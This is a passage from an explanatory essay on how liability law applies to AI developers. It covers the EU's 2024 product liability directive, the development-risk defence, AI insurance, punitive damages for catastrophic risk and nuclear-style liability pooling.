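| Run the test and take the precautions it calls for | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer bears the total cost, so it runs the test. Under negligence, the test costs the developer $0.9 million on average, because it might have to take the extensive precautions if it learned that the product was riskier. A well-informed court would find the developer negligent for skipping the test, because the test would have prevented $1.2 million of expected harm for $0.9 million. But the victims would first have to show that the test was available and what it would probably have found.

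### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, but not to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, so a failure does not automatically mean that the product was defective. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

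Victims usually know much less about an AI model than its developer does, so the directive helps them obtain evidence. If a victim presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. This could well include a safety case and any upper bound in it. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can also obtain evidence from the victim if it shows a need for it.

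A court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes causation too. In especially complex cases, a victim who faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or causation only has to show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

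Breaking the EU's voluntary Code of Practice would not by itself trigger the presumption that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules, but breaching the AI Act might. A developer that never calculated an upper bound on the risk would have nothing to disclose, so the duty to disclose evidence does not remove the incentive to avoid measuring risk. Strict liability weakens that incentive, because the developer pays for damage caused by a defect whether or not it measured the risk.

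The directive also prevents a developer from limiting its liability to victims by contract, or reducing it because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. As long as the developer controls the product, it is liable for defects caused by its software updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

The rules still do not cover many losses from AI. They cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. They exclude property used only for business and data used even partly for business. Most losses from an attack on a company like Hugging Face would therefore not qualify. Nor would money that an AI agent lost through a bad trade. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan has the client bear losses caused by its AI agent.

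Harm during testing is another gap, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal that would have made negligence claims easier to prove. In October, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps and incidents before commercial release with Brando Benifei, a lawmaker calling for new rules, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to revive the liability rules.

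Victims may also have to wait for their own governments, because an EU directive generally gives people rights against private companies only once national law implements it. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, but it was still before parliament in June 2026, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026).

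### Errors that nobody could have discovered

The directive keeps an exception called the development-risk defence. A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The victim then bears the loss, as under negligence.

The defence depends on what could have been known at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the standard for the same defence in the EU's earlier directive was the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, even if the rest of the industry had not caught up with it. Sampling error will therefore rarely qualify, since a larger test would usually have revealed the defect. The defence is better suited to model error that no researcher had yet thought of.

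The new directive also requires a manufacturer to show that the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer controlled the product, which includes being able to update it. Previously, the manufacturer only had to show that the defect was undiscoverable when it put the product into circulation. If a developer releases a chatbot in January, researchers publish a way to detect a dangerous flaw in June, and the flaw injures someone in September, the developer can no longer rely on what was unknown in January.

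Courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers risks that are known in general but undetectable in a particular item. In 2001 an English court considered claims by patients infected with hepatitis C through blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period covered by the claims no test could identify the infected bags. The court rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. Germany's highest civil court had taken a similar view in 1995 about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. But in 1999 a Dutch court accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV that the tests of the time could not detect.

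AI developers are in a similar position to the blood suppliers. They know that a large model will sometimes give a harmful answer but cannot say which query will produce it. On the English court's reasoning, this general knowledge would defeat the defence. A written upper bound would make the knowledge easy to prove. Still, a developer would gain little by not calculating one, because researchers have published so much about how models fail.

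National governments can disallow the defence. Under the earlier directive, Finland and Luxembourg abolished it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. A country that wants to keep its rule must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exception must be limited to specific kinds of product, justified by the public interest, and proportionate. A government could propose one for AI systems, but it would have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

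Germany already has a stricter rule for medicines. The German insurers' association GDV (2026) explains that since 1976 drug companies have been liable even for harmful effects that nobody could have recognised when the medicine went on sale. They must also hold insurance or equivalent cover. Parliament tightened the rule in 2002, and the current reform would leave it essentially unchanged.

In return, German law caps a drug company's liability at €600,000 for each person and €120 million for each medicine, so patients still bear part of a very large loss. *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Schäfer, 2026) explains that, for most other products, the reform would abolish Germany's existing cap on total liability and allow claims for late-appearing injuries for up to 25 years after a product goes on sale.

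### Losses too large for the developer to pay

Even strict, uncapped liability does little for injured people if the company is insolvent, as the volunteers in the London drug trial found. The EU directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably not funded with public money, but does not require them to.

Compulsory insurance is the most direct remedy. If the developer with $25 million had to insure against the full $100 million, a fair premium would be $10 million with no precautions and $4 million with standard ones. Standard precautions would cost $2 million and save $6 million in premiums, so the developer would take them. With the premium and precautions totaling $6 million, it would not launch a product worth less than that to it. This is the right result because the product would do more expected harm than good.

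Liability insurance rewards precautions only if the insurer can observe them. If it can't, it has to charge every developer the same premium, and a developer saves nothing by being careful. The insurer also has to estimate the chance of an accident, so it faces the same extrapolation problem as the developer. But it loses money if its estimate is too low, so it has a reason to prefer an upper bound.

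Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A few companies began selling cover specifically for AI. Armilla launched a policy in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combined insurance with a safety standard and audits. The cover available to frontier developers seems small compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had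 obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, but one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower.

Insurers worry especially about many customers making claims at once. If 10,000 businesses each have an independent 1% chance of a claim, an insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130. If they all rely on the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, there will usually be no claims, but one time in 100 there will be 10,000. Adding more customers doesn't reduce this risk. The risk resembles model error, where a single mistaken assumption affects every case.

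In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil addresses harm that no insurer could cover. Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages after smaller accidents that revealed a risk of catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while courts could still enforce payment.

For example, a system might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 million. If the same kind of failure has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $5 million accident instead, the court would have to add $1 billion, or 200 times the compensation, to the damages for that accident to make the developer bear the expected $10 million. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and courts normally award punitive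 damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil's approach would therefore probably need substantial legal change.

The award would also depend on an estimate that nobody can check. If the chance of catastrophe were ten times higher or lower than estimated, the right amount would be $10 billion or $100 million instead of $1 billion. A small developer could pay neither $1 billion nor the damages from a catastrophe, and some states, including California, do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages. A developer might also reduce its liability by preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Still, the proposal would make developers care about harms for which they could never be sued afterwards.

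The nuclear industry pools its risks instead. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each large American reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, paid over several years. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The Japanese government estimates that the Fukushima accident, including the clean-up, will cost roughly ten times as much.

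Kierans and colleagues see the act as a possible model for AI. They suggest certifying developers that document their safety practices and linking certification to a cap on liability. They acknowledge that the nuclear cap limits what operators pay without limiting the damage they might do. In the earlier example, a cap below $33 million would have the same effect as low assets, and under strict liability the developer would stop taking precautions.

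Pooling can weaken incentives as well. If ten developers shared the cost of the $100 million accident equally, each would pay $10 million. A developer's share of its own expected harm would then be $1 million without precautions and $0.4 million with them, so it would not spend $2 million on them voluntarily. Nuclear operators have dealt with this partly by inspecting one another's plants through an organisation they founded in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Government inspectors also enforce safety rules at every plant.

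An AI pool would have fewer members than the nuclear scheme and less evidence for setting contributions. If 10 frontier developers each promised $1 billion, the pool would hold $10 billion, less than the nuclear scheme. Because the developers use similar training methods, if one had a failure, the others might face claims at about the same time. The pool could still pay victims of moderately large accidents promptly, but it would cover only 1% of the loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its members would also have a financial reason to examine each other's safety cases.
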